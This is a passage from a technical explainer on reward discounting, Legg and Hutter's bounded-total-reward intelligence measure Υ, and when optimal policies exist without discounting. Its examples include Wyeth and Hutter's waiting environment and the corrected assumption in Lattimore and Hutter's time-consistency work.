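Planning also becomes harder, because the best action in an MDP can depend on the agent's age as well as on the state. With quadratic weights, the robot that can leave room A for the higher-reward room B should stay at step 1 and move at step 2. Values also take longer to compute, because an update multiplies errors by k/(k+1), which approaches 1 as k grows, instead of by a constant γ. Looking n steps ahead from step k reduces an error only to k/(k+n) of its size, so an agent at step 1,000 needs to look 99,000 steps ahead to reduce an error of 1 to 0.01.

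Moghimi and colleagues face the same difficulty with hyperbolic weights. For endless tasks, they follow the chosen weights up to a planning horizon and switch to geometric discounting beyond it, and they prove a bound on the resulting loss. They also criticise the deep learning system of Fedus and colleagues for using one policy at all times, although the best policy under hyperbolic weights varies with time. When Moghimi and colleagues let the policy depend on the time step, their agents learned faster and scored higher in a simple environment and on Atari games.

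Without geometric weights, an agent also loses a short cut in bandit problems. With them, it can act optimally by calculating a number called the Gittins index for each machine separately and pulling the machine with the highest index. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) notes that all proofs that this strategy is optimal rely on geometric discounting and an infinite horizon, and that the result is false in general for other weights.

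Quadratic weights have a drawback when the agent may face any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that, with these weights, no policy can make the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrink to zero on average over time in every such environment. With geometric weights, some policy can, although no computer could run it.

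The proof for quadratic weights compares two environments. In the first, "up" always gives reward 1/2 and "down" always gives 1/4. The second is identical until the agent has chosen "down" at every step from some late step t to step 2t, after which "down" gives 1. To tell them apart, the agent must explore by choosing "down" for as many steps as it has already taken. If it does this repeatedly, it keeps losing a fixed fraction of its value in the first environment. If it eventually stops exploring this way, its value in the second stays at 1/2 or below, although at least 5/8 is possible.

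Geometric weights avoid this dilemma because they let the agent ignore rewards that take too long to unlock. Lattimore and Hutter's policy starts a burst of exploration at step t with probability 1/t and continues it for about ln t steps. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, yet they take up only about 100 of the first million steps. A longer horizon thus makes learning easier when limited exploration reveals all there is to know, as in Hutter's MDPs, but it sets a standard that no policy can meet when the exploration needed grows with the horizon.

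### Discount functions in a simulated agent

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several kinds of weights on a simulated agent. AIμ is Hutter's name for an agent that knows its environment μ and maximises its value. Because the agent already knows its environment, differences in behaviour should come from the weights and not from learning. The program approximated AIμ by sampling possible futures, looking 10 steps ahead in most runs and 7 with power weights.

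At each step the agent could take an immediate reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000 by choosing the other action six times in a row. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792 and always working towards the large one earned 33,000. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

| Weights | Setting | Behaviour | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
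|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ of 0.4 or less | Always takes the small reward | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric | γ of 0.6 or more | Always works towards the large reward | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1.0 to 1.6 | Always takes the small reward | 792 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | Keeps planning to work towards the large reward, never starts | 792 | 200 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 2.0 to 3.0 | Always works towards the large reward | 33,000 | 0 |
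| Power | exponent 1.01 | Changes from small to large rewards with age | 15,412 | 0 |

At γ = 0.5 the agent switched erratically between the two courses, probably because their values were too close for the sampling to separate. The hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 procrastinated like the agent that looks two steps ahead. At every step it planned to take the small reward once more and then begin the six steps towards the large one. The power agent took only small rewards for about 100 steps, then mixed the two courses, and finally worked only towards the large reward.

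These patterns match the theory, but they appeared at settings where the paper's formulas do not predict them. A larger κ should make a hyperbolic agent less patient, but the simulated agent became more patient. Even with κ = 3, a reward of 1,000 six steps away counts for 1,000/19, or about 53, while seven small rewards add up to 28 at full weight. The agent should therefore have worked towards the large reward at every κ in the test. The power agent should have done so from its first step, when the large reward already counted for about 140. The stated weights alone cannot explain the short-sighted behaviour, so something in the program or its sampling must have contributed. The runs therefore illustrate procrastination and a growing horizon but do not confirm when either occurs.

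## Why require total reward to be at most one?

Legg and Hutter want a single number for how intelligent an agent is, whether it is an animal, a person or a program. After comparing many informal definitions, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a number, they need a score for each environment and a way to combine the scores, and bounding total reward by one helps with both.

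### From a family of measures to a single one

The argument appeared in 2006 and again, with small changes, in 2007. It starts from the normalised discounted value. The patient agent beats the quick one only when γ is high, so a measure of intelligence based on this value would rank the two agents differently depending on γ. Legg and Hutter object in their 2006 paper that this gives a range of intelligence tests, when they want a single test.

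Quadratic weights would remove γ, but Legg and Hutter look for something simpler still. They find it by separating the two jobs of discounting, keeping the total finite and setting a time preference. Weights are only one way of doing the first job. Another is to admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter call such environments reward-summable. In them, the plain sum is a usable value:

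V = E[r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …] ≤ 1

Legg and Hutter regard time preference as already part of the rewards. Someone designing an environment to favor quick results can give larger rewards for early successes than for late ones, and the agent just collects as much reward as it can. This approach requires an extra condition on environments. Previously each single reward had to lie between 0 and 1, and now the total must as well.

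This argument shows that a finite value doesn't require γ. An agent's score may still reflect some time preference, depending on how Legg and Hutter combine the environments.

### Adding up values across environments

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment's probabilities on some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of a policy π is then

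Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the value of π in environment μ and the sum runs over all computable reward-summable environments.

The weights are a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test say 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well but gives 58 next. Under Υ, an agent that assumes the simpler rule does better on average, because environments that follow simple rules have larger weights.

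Suppose an agent has values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 in three environments with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024, so they contribute 0.0625, 0.0281 and 0.0001 to Υ. If the third environment instead gave the agent a total reward of 5,000, it would contribute 4.9, far more than the other two combined. If every environment of complexity K could give a total reward as large as 4^K, the sum over environments could be infinite. Discounting originally solved the same problem for sums over time. With a common bound of 1, no environment can contribute more than its weight.

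The weights add up to at most 1. If you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, you get a given program of K bits with probability 2^(−K). On Legg and Hutter's reference machine, no complete program is the beginning of another, so one series of tosses can't produce two of them, and the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1. Since the total reward in each environment also lies between 0 and 1, so does Υ.

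Υ is also the total reward an agent can expect if coin tosses pick its environment, choosing each environment μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and the agent doesn't know which one was picked. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, under weak technical conditions, any intelligence measure that averages performance over environments equals, up to a constant factor, performance in one particular environment. The agent with the highest Υ is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and present Υ as a definition of intelligence, leaving practical tests for later.

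Normalised discounted value also lies between 0 and 1, so it would allow the same addition. The need for a common scale is therefore a reason to normalise, but it doesn't favour a bounded total over discounting. That choice depends on how each handles time preference.

### Where the time preference goes

One of Legg and Hutter's example environments is a playground slide. At step k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for a reward of 0. After climbing, it slides down at the next step whatever it does, and sliding at step k gives a reward of 2^(−k). An agent that always rests receives 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16 in total. An agent that climbs at every opportunity receives 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

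These shrinking rewards are equivalent to ordinary discounting. If resting always gave a reward of 1/16 and sliding always gave 1, then weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would produce the same totals, and those are the normalised weights for γ = 1/2. A discount factor this low makes the agent very impatient. All rewards after step 10 add up to less than 0.001, so an agent that takes ten steps to understand the slide can gain almost no reward from it afterwards.

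The same conversion works for any weights w_1, w_2, … that add up to at most 1. Take an environment whose rewards r_i lie between 0 and 1, and build a second one that behaves identically but pays w_i · r_i at step i. Its total cannot exceed w_1 + w_2 + …, so it is reward-summable. Its undiscounted value is

E[w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + w_3 r_3 + …]

which is the discounted value in the original environment. With w_i = (1−γ)γ^(i−1), it is the normalised value for γ.

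If an agent knows the weights and none of them is zero, it can divide each reward by its weight and act as it would have with the original rewards. An agent that doesn't know them has a harder task. Legg and Hutter describe a simple learner that keeps a table of average rewards and usually picks the action with the highest average. With weights for γ = 0.95, a reward at step 50 is only 8.1% as large as the same success would have brought at step 1. If the learner tries an action worth 0.1 at step 1 and another worth 1 at step 50, it will rank the worse action higher. Both formulations assign the same value to a given course of behaviour, but a particular program may behave worse when the discount is built into its rewards.

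Υ includes the converted environments for every sequence of weights that a computer can calculate. The task that the patient and the quick agent face appears in countless versions, including ones with weights for γ = 0.95, weights for γ = 0.999 and quadratic weights. Υ thus averages over time preferences just as it averages over tasks, and preferences with a short description count for more.

This average still ranks one of the two agents above the other. Suppose only the versions for γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.999 existed. The patient agent has a value of 0.21 in the first and 0.94 in the second, and the quick agent has 0.9 in both. The patient agent then scores higher only if the second version has more than about 95% of the weight. Program lengths on the reference machine determine the weights, so the choice of machine now partly determines which agent scores higher, as the choice of γ did before.

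Legg and Hutter knew that Υ depends on the choice of machine. Changing the machine multiplies each weight by a factor that stays within fixed limits, and they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor if the machine is simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be for other machines. In one example, the first action decides whether the agent receives full reward forever or nothing at all, and the machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every policy that always opens with the same action then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever it does afterwards. The paper's version of Υ uses discounting, but the example also works for undiscounted totals if the environment gives a single reward of 1. Bounding total reward removes the discount rate as a free parameter but leaves the choice of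 machine, which is much harder to inspect than a number between 0 and 1.

Requiring total reward to be at most one allows a wider range of environments than discounting does, because not every reward-summable environment is a converted version of a discounted one. For example, an environment may give a reward of 1 for a finished bridge, whether the agent finishes it at step 100 or at step 1,000. With γ = 0.95, step 100 has a normalised weight of only 0.0003, so a discounted environment would have to give a reward of about 3,200 at that step to match it, far above the permitted maximum of 1. Any other fixed weights also shrink towards zero, so they fail in the same way at some later step. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter note that leaving time preference to the environment allows far more complex preferences than discount weights do. One task can have a deadline, a second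 can lose value gradually and a third can keep its full value indefinitely, whereas a common discount makes late completion worth less in all of them.

### Too few reward levels

The conversion can require infinitely many different rewards, and Legg and Hutter's two papers handle this differently. The 2006 paper deliberately allows only finitely many, so that an agent cannot receive an unlimited amount of information in one step. The 2007 paper also requires a finite set of signals from the environment, each of which includes a reward. But its slide example gives rewards of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, so it needs infinitely many different rewards.

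If there are only finitely many reward levels, one of them is the smallest above zero, say 0.01. A reward-summable environment can then give at most 100 non-zero rewards in an endless run, because 101 would add up to more than 1. Scaled rewards soon fall below this minimum. With γ = 0.95, the first weight is 0.05, and from step 33 on the scaled reward for even a perfect result would be less than 0.01. No choice of weights would allow the quick agent, which gets a non-zero reward in every cycle, to exist in such an environment.

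Legg and Hutter could drop the limit on reward levels, as their examples in effect do. It is also possible to keep the limit and pay at random. Before the first step, the environment secretly draws a step T, with probability w_T for each step. It then pays r_T at step T and 0 at all other steps. (If the weights add up to less than 1, the remaining probability is the chance that no payday ever comes.) There is at most one payment, and it is at most 1, so the total never exceeds the bound. The expected total is

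w_1 · E[r_1] + w_2 · E[r_2] + w_3 · E[r_3] + …

which is the discounted value once more, and the only reward levels it needs are the original ones and 0.

For this to work, the agent must behave up to step T as it would have in the original environment, where it saw a reward at every step. The environment can therefore show r_i in the observation at step i without delivering it as reward. The hidden draw then gives the agent no reason to change its plans, because until a reward is delivered, the probabilities of the remaining steps keep their original ratios, which is the condition for time consistency. After the reward is delivered, nothing the agent does affects its total reward.

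With geometric weights, the one step whose reward the agent receives always has a 1−γ chance of coming next, if it has not come already. This resembles interpreting 1−γ as the chance that the run ends at each step. But when a run ends at random, the agent keeps all the reward it has collected, which may add up to hundreds, whereas here it receives only the reward from that one step.

Giving reward once at random makes the measurement noisier than scaling every reward. In the coin game with γ = 0.95, "always guess 1" has a normalised value of 1/2. If the environment scales every reward, a run's total has a standard deviation of about 0.08. If it gives reward once at random, the total is either 0 or 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A tester would then need 39 times as many runs to estimate the value equally precisely.

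A more serious drawback is that the agent can no longer learn its goal from the reward, although Legg and Hutter chose a reward signal for that purpose. No reward is left by the time the agent learns what earns it, so the agent would have to guess that one of the numbers in its observations shows the reward it might receive. Dividing the reward helps somewhat. The environment can draw 100 reward times independently and give a hundredth of the current reward for each one. The expected total is unchanged and still cannot exceed 1, but the agent may now receive up to 100 rewards. If the original rewards are 0 and 1, multiples of 0.01 are sufficient. Still, the smallest positive reward always limits how often an agent can learn from being rewarded.

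### Is a bounded total realistic?

Legg and Hutter report a common criticism of their definition. Critics accept that total reward can easily be bounded in a game such as chess, but ask why it should be bounded when the environment is the universe.

Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of what happens, like the pain a person feels on touching something hot, rather than something the universe provides. Although this interpretation takes place inside the body in humans, the agent in the model can't have full control over its reward. If it did, it could give itself the maximum all the time, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs, and the measure would become meaningless. The most accurate model would therefore have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. The bound is a rule for the goal system, which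 they treat as part of the environment for simplicity.

This answers the objection that the bound contradicts physics. It also shows that the choice of a time preference falls to whoever builds the goal system. Legg and Hutter mention geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to bound the total, but a designer who follows this suggestion for a single robot still has to choose γ. Alternatively, the goal system could add up the rewards and stop giving them once the total reaches 1. An office robot that receives 0.01 per cup of coffee would then have no reason to bring the 101st. Only Υ requires no choice of time preference, because it averages over many goal systems.

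The bound is difficult to apply in practice because no general method can determine whether a program satisfies it. For example, a program might give no reward while it searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, then give a reward of 1 at every step after finding one. Its total reward exceeds 1 only if the conjecture is false. A method that could settle every such question would also solve the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of determining whether any given program ever stops.

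Legg and Veness (2011) ran into this difficulty in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* when they turned Υ into a test a computer can run. Their test generates random programs in a tiny programming language, uses each one as an environment and averages an agent's results. A counter that stops rewards once the total reaches 1 would enforce the bound on any program. But a random program that gives a reward of 0.5 on most steps would then reach the limit long before an agent could learn anything.

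Legg and Veness also considered geometric discounting, which would have let them stop a trial once the remaining rewards carried negligible weight. They decided against it because it wastes computing time when the aim is to study learning over long periods, since the late steps count least even though the agent has learned most by then. Instead they used undiscounted trials of fixed length and limited each reward to between −100 and 100.

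Trial length then affected the ranking. The agents included several standard learning algorithms and MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI. MC-AIXI came first in trials of 100,000 steps. In shorter trials all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer came first, though the standard algorithms kept their order. Legg and Veness suggest that MC-AIXI's complex model of the world takes longer to learn but is the most powerful in the end. Attempts to adjust MC-AIXI to do as well in short trials failed. When they tried discounting, the results resembled those of shorter trials without it. Trial length therefore did in practice what γ does, so Legg and Hutter again had a family of tests instead of the single test they wanted.

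A free parameter can be useful to people who build agents. Lattimore and Hutter call the undiscounted approach elegant, but point out that discount weights give whoever controls the agent an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted it is. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.999, for example, makes the agent more patient without changing the rewards. Without discounting, whoever controls the agent has to rescale the reward of every step, and an agent that has already learned the old rewards must learn the new ones. This objection matters little for Υ as a definition of intelligence, because Legg and Hutter were trying to avoid a definition that anyone can adjust.

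### Negative rewards and the meaning of zero

If no reward is negative, the running total never decreases, so an upper bound is enough to make it converge. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the measure to punishments, which are rewards between −1 and 0. An upper bound is then no longer enough, because rewards of 1, −1, 1, −1, … produce a running total that never exceeds 1 but alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Alexander and Hutter therefore admit a computable environment only if every agent's *expected* total exists and lies between −1 and 1.

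Alexander and Hutter's condition limits the average total reward over all runs to at most one, whereas Legg and Hutter's limits the total in every run. An environment that gives three rewards of 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise nothing, has an expected total of 0.75. Alexander and Hutter's condition allows it, but Legg and Hutter's excludes it because some runs total 3.

As in the example of the robot's trip to a goal, adding a constant to every reward is harmless with discounting, but in an undiscounted sum it accumulates without end. Adding 0.001 per step pushes the total past Legg and Hutter's bound of one by step 1,001 at the latest, and subtracting 1 from every reward drives every total to minus infinity. Additions are safe only if their own sum is finite and the new totals stay within the bound. For example, adding 0.1 at step 1, 0.05 at step 2, 0.025 at step 3 and so on raises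 every policy's value by 0.2, which is safe if no total then exceeds one.

Without discounting, zero therefore has a special role, as the reward an agent gets at every step once there is nothing more to win or lose. Alexander and Hutter illustrate this with a player who may walk away from a slot machine. The player should never leave if the machine always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should leave at once if it always pays between −1 and 0 dollars. Subtracting a dollar from every payment thus reverses the player's decision, though it would make no difference if the player had to stay.

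This difference also affects how rewards can be reversed. With discounting, Leike and Hutter can replace each reward r by 1 − r. A policy with a normalised value of 0.8 then has a value of 0.2, so the best policy becomes the worst. In a reward-summable environment, the same replacement would make the rewards add up to infinity. Replacing r by −r works, because it turns an expected total of 0.8 into −0.8 and keeps every environment within Alexander and Hutter's limits, but it requires negative rewards.

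Alexander and Hutter use this reversal to give the measure a natural zero point. In Legg and Hutter's version, an agent that repeats one action forever has a positive score, because some environments reward that action and none can punish it. If rewards can be negative, every environment has a twin that differs only in the signs of its rewards. If the reference machine assigns both twins the same complexity, any agent that ignores its rewards has a Υ of exactly 0, because its gains in one environment cancel its losses in the other. Alexander and Hutter show how to modify a reference machine so that it assigns twins the same complexity. Legg and Veness had already used a similar device in their test, where the first bit of each program determines the sign of all its rewards and a random agent scores 0.

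### Later versions of the measure

Later work has used both formulations. Leike and Hutter define universal intelligence with general discount weights and normalised values, and mention in a footnote that the 2007 paper doesn't discount explicitly. Their values still lie between 0 and 1, so Leike and Hutter can add them across environments, as the 2007 paper does.

Discounting also helps Leike and Hutter's proofs, because rewards after a late enough step hardly affect the value in any environment. They conclude that a program can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing a long enough list of AIXI's first actions and doing anything afterwards. No single cut-off step works for all reward-summable environments, because whichever step is chosen, some environment gives its whole reward just after that step. This also means an optimal policy may not exist.

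Alexander and colleagues keep the undiscounted sum and, like Legg and Hutter, leave any discounting to the environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. It again uses geometric discounting, with the same γ for every environment, and multiplies the discounted sum by 1−γ to keep values between 0 and 1.

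## Is there still a best policy without discounting?

Requiring total reward to be at most one gives every policy a finite value, but it doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. For every policy, there may be another that is slightly better. Discount weights with a finite sum do guarantee a best policy if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations.

### A reward that grows while the agent waits

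In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Action 0 does nothing. The first time the agent takes action 1, at step t, it earns 1 − 1/t and never earns anything again. Total reward stays below 1, so the environment is reward-summable.

Acting at step t earns 1 − 1/t, which is 0.9 at step 10, 0.99 at step 100 and 0.999 at step 1,000. Waiting from step t to step t + 1 always adds 1/(t(t+1)). Choosing the step at random doesn't help, because the expected reward is then an average of numbers below 1, and acting at a late enough step earns more. So no policy is optimal. The policy that always waits earns 0, the lowest possible value.

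Yet an agent that takes the more promising action at every step waits forever. Acting at step t earns 1 − 1/t, but an agent that waits can still earn a total as close to 1 as it likes by acting later, so waiting always looks better.

These are the rewards that the agent with a two-step horizon postponed forever, shifted by one step. That agent had a best plan at every step but kept abandoning it. The undiscounted agent's preferences never change, but it has no best plan.

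Hutter had used the same rewards in 2006 to criticise a different idea, which was to give an agent a fixed lifetime of m steps and let m grow without limit. For any finite m, the best plan is to act at the last step, so the agent waits longer as m grows, and in the limit it never acts. A huge but finite lifetime is hardly better. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter wonders whether the choice of lifetime matters much if it is simple to describe and large enough, such as 2^(2^16) steps. With these rewards it would matter a great deal, because the agent would wait for a number of steps that has 19,729 digits.

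The same work contains a more elaborate example, which Hutter gives under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". For every s days of work in a row, an agent may take s² days of holiday, and it earns 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work. If it lives for 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. Alternating between two days of work and four days off would earn only about 73. An agent that lives for 10,100 days should work for the first 100. As the lifetime grows without limit, so does the opening stretch of work, and in the limit the agent works forever and earns nothing.

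With a discount factor, the agent in the waiting example eventually acts. Delaying from step t to step t+1 is better only if γ · t/(t+1) is greater than (t−1)/t, that is, when t is below 1/√(1−γ). With γ = 0.999, the agent acts at step 32 and receives a reward of 0.97. Raising γ towards 1 postpones the action without limit, just as lengthening the lifetime does.

### Why discount weights guarantee a best policy

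If two policies behave identically for the first n steps, their expected rewards over those steps are the same. The weighted sum of each policy's later rewards lies between 0 and Γ_{n+1}, the total weight of all later steps. Their values therefore differ by at most Γ_{n+1}, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

If the only restriction is a bound on total reward, two policies that agree for the first n steps can differ in value by almost 1, however large n is. For example, the policy that acts at step 1,000,001 and the policy that never acts are identical for a million steps, but the first earns 0.999999 and the second earns 0.

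This matters because of how one would construct a best policy. The construction starts with a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum, the least upper bound on the values policies can achieve. There are only finitely many first actions, so infinitely many policies in the sequence share one of them, and the construction keeps only those. There are also only finitely many ways to respond to everything that can happen in the first step, so infinitely many of the remaining policies respond in the same way, and the construction again keeps only those. Repeating this for every later step defines a single policy. For any n, this policy agrees for n steps with policies arbitrarily late in the sequence.

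With discount weights, the constructed policy's value is, for every n, within Γ_{n+1} of the values of the policies in the series that match it through step n. Its value must therefore equal the value that the series approaches, so the policy is optimal. The construction also produces a policy in the waiting example, where the series is "act at step 1", "act at step 2" and so on. All but the first of these policies wait at step 1, and all but the first two wait at step 2, so the constructed policy always waits. Its value is 0, although the values in the series approach 1.

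### Continuity

Continuity fails here. Wyeth and Hutter define it for any function that assigns a number to each history, such as its total reward. The function is continuous at an endless history if, as n grows, the lowest and highest values among all histories that share its first n steps both approach its own value. If this holds for every history, an optimal policy exists, by essentially the argument above. The result also covers functions other than sums of rewards, and environments that may stop at some step.

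In the waiting example, the condition fails only at the history in which the agent waits forever, but that is enough to leave the agent without an optimal policy. That history's total is 0, yet however large n is, some histories that begin with n steps of waiting have totals close to 1. The condition holds at every other history, because the total is settled once the agent acts.

Continuity restores much of what discounting provided. If rewards are never negative and each step has only finitely many possible outcomes, continuity limits late reward. Each environment then has numbers ε_1, ε_2, … that shrink to zero, such that no history earns more than ε_n after step n. To see why, suppose that for every n some history earned more than 0.1 after step n. The selection argument would then yield a single history that shares each of its beginnings with one of these histories. Its total is finite,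 so from some step on it earns less than 0.05 more. But however late the step, some history that matches it up to that step still goes on to earn more than 0.1, which contradicts continuity.

Discount weights impose one such limit on every environment, while continuity lets each environment have its own. But continuity still excludes tasks without a deadline, such as the bridge that earns 1 whenever it is finished. That task has a best policy even without continuity, since finishing at any step earns the full reward. The waiting example has no best policy because it combines unlimited delay with a reward that keeps improving.

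In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter prefers to weight the reward at step k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k. These weights have a finite sum, so a best policy exists, but they limit late rewards so loosely that the agent's effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. The weights are also irregular, with step 1,000,000 getting more weight than most of the steps just before it because its number has a shorter description.

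### An assumption that was too weak

Lattimore and Hutter wanted their theory of time consistency to cover undiscounted rewards as well, so they needed a condition under which optimal policies exist. *Time Consistent Discounting* states one as its Assumption 7. With all weights equal to 1, it says that for every policy π

E[the reward π earns from step t onward] → 0 as t grows

The paper then states that an optimal policy exists whenever this holds, provided that there are finitely many actions and observations and that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

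The waiting example satisfies the assumption, because a policy that acts at step 50 earns nothing after step 50, and a policy that never acts earns nothing at all. Every other reward-summable environment satisfies it too, because each policy's expected total reward is finite, so the part that comes after step t must shrink to zero as t grows. The theorem as printed therefore implies that every reward-summable environment has an optimal policy, which is false. The environment in which the paper's two-step agent keeps postponing is a counterexample, because it has no optimal policy if all weights are 1.

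The error is in the proof that values are continuous. The proof compares two policies that agree up to step t and bounds the difference between their values by what each earns afterwards. It then lets t grow and uses the assumption to conclude that both amounts vanish. But the assumption applies only to a fixed policy, and the second policy changes with t. If the first policy always waits and the second acts at step t+1, the second policy earns 1 − 1/(t+1) after step t, which increases with t.

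One might suspect that the assumption was meant to refer to the best value still achievable after step t, which stays at 1 for an agent that keeps waiting. The printed definition, however, clearly uses the policy's own value. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, repaired the condition in the manuscript of a longer version, which the journal *Theoretical Computer Science* published in 2014. The new Assumption 9 requires

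σ_t = sup over all policies π of E[the reward π earns from step t onward] → 0 as t grows

where "sup" is the smallest number that no policy exceeds. In the waiting example σ_t is 1 for every t, because some policy always acts later still, so the revised theorem doesn't apply. The proof now works. Two policies that agree until step t differ in value by at most σ_t, which plays the part that the remaining discount weight played before.

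If the discount weights have a finite sum, both versions of the assumption hold automatically. The correction therefore affects only weights with an infinite sum, such as hyperbolic ones or no discounting, but there it is substantial. Lattimore and Hutter say that Legg and Hutter's undiscounted approach "can be made to work" if all environments satisfy the assumption, which in its corrected version requires more than keeping total reward below one. The manuscript calls the assumption necessary for guaranteeing an optimal policy, but the bridge violates it and still has one, so "sufficient" is more accurate.

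Assumption 9 is easier to satisfy than continuity because it concerns expected reward. In the environment that secretly draws a single payday before the first step, a payment of 1 can arrive at any step, however late, so the total reward of a history isn't continuous. But the probability that the payday is still to come shrinks to zero whatever the agent does, so Assumption 9 holds and a best policy exists.

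Limiting an environment to finitely many reward levels guarantees a best policy if the environment is deterministic, but not if it is random. In a deterministic environment, only finitely many totals up to 1 are then possible, so one of the totals the agent can reach must be the largest. A random environment can reproduce the waiting example with rewards of 0 and 1 alone, by giving 1 with probability 1 − 1/t when the agent first acts at step t.

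### Settling for almost the best

Almost optimal policies always exist when total reward is at most one. The values of all policies then have a least upper bound, and by definition, for any chosen distance, some policy has a value within that distance of the bound. In the waiting example, acting at step 100 comes within 0.01 of the bound, and acting at step 1,000 comes within 0.001.

Lattimore and Hutter warn that without their assumption even near-optimal policies may not exist, but this can happen only if totals are unbounded. Suppose an agent could act only once, and acting at step t earned 1 at each of the next t steps. The possible totals would be 1, 2, 3 and so on, so no policy would be near-optimal.

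Accepting a near-optimal policy means choosing a tolerance, which is a free parameter like γ. The agent must also commit to the policy it chooses, because otherwise it can wait forever even though every plan it picks is nearly optimal. Suppose that at every step it finds a plan whose value is within 0.01 of the bound and takes that plan's first action. At step 1 it might plan to act at step 100. At step 100, acting immediately would be good enough, but so would a plan to act at step 200, so it might keep waiting. The same can happen again at step 200.

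The same question arises for universal intelligence. Calling AIXI the agent with the highest Υ assumes that some agent attains the highest possible score. The waiting example is one of the environments that count towards Υ, but it doesn't show whether such an agent exists, because a delay that gains a little there may lose more in other environments. The bound on total reward guarantees that Υ has a least upper bound and that some agents come arbitrarily close to it, but not that any agent reaches it.

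### Finite Markov decision processes

The waiting example needs infinitely many states because the reward for acting is different at every step. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy exists even with γ = 1, if the total rewards are finite. The intuition is that such an MDP has only finitely many rules that assign one action to each state (1,024 with ten states and two actions), and one of these rules is at least as good as any other policy. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, trace the study of such undiscounted problems to Leonard Savage in 1965. They attribute the first proof that an optimal policy exists to a 1981 book by Van der Wal.

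Finding that rule is harder than with discounting. Suppose that in some state the agent can either stay, which earns 0, or leave, which earns 1 and ends the run. Leaving immediately earns the best possible total, 1. Staying for one step and then acting optimally also earns 1, so both actions have the same optimal value, and an agent that compares these values has no reason to leave. If it always breaks the tie by staying, it never earns any reward.

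The Bellman equation for this state, with γ = 1 and without the normalising factor, is

V = max(V, 1)

Without discounting, every V of at least 1 solves the equation V = max(V, 1). Value iteration started from 0 reaches the correct value of 1 after one update. If it starts from 5, it remains at 5, and the agent strictly prefers staying because it expects 5 from staying and only 1 from leaving. With γ = 0.99, the equation becomes V = max(0.99V, 1), whose only solution is 1. Staying is then worth 0.99, so the agent leaves.

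The reason becomes clearer if one follows an agent that always chooses an action with the highest optimal value. Let V* be the best achievable value of a state. After t steps, the agent satisfies

V*(s_1) = E[r_1 + … + r_t] + E[V*(s_{t+1})]

The first term on the right is the reward collected so far, and the second is the reward still available. The agent's policy is optimal only if the second term shrinks to zero. For the agent that always stays, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 at every step. Discounting multiplies the second term by γ^t, so that term goes to zero. Without discounting, the agent needs another rule to make it collect the available reward.

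### Policy gradients without discounting

Lee and Ryu study algorithms that avoid this trap by adjusting the policy directly. A policy gradient method repeatedly calculates how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would affect the policy's value, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that value. Most proofs that such methods converge assume that γ is below 1.

Lee and Ryu were motivated by language models, which developers train with rewards based on human judgements or on automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. Much of this work uses γ = 1, and the model typically receives one finite reward at the end of its output. Lee and Ryu point out that theory based on discounting doesn't cover this case. Ribera Borrell and colleagues had derived a formula for the gradient of undiscounted reward in their work on random stopping times, but they hadn't analysed whether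 the algorithms converge.

Lee and Ryu assume finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, which may be negative. They also assume that, for every policy and starting state, the positive rewards and the negative rewards each have a finite expected sum. A finite MDP whose rewards are never negative and never add up to more than 1 satisfies these assumptions.

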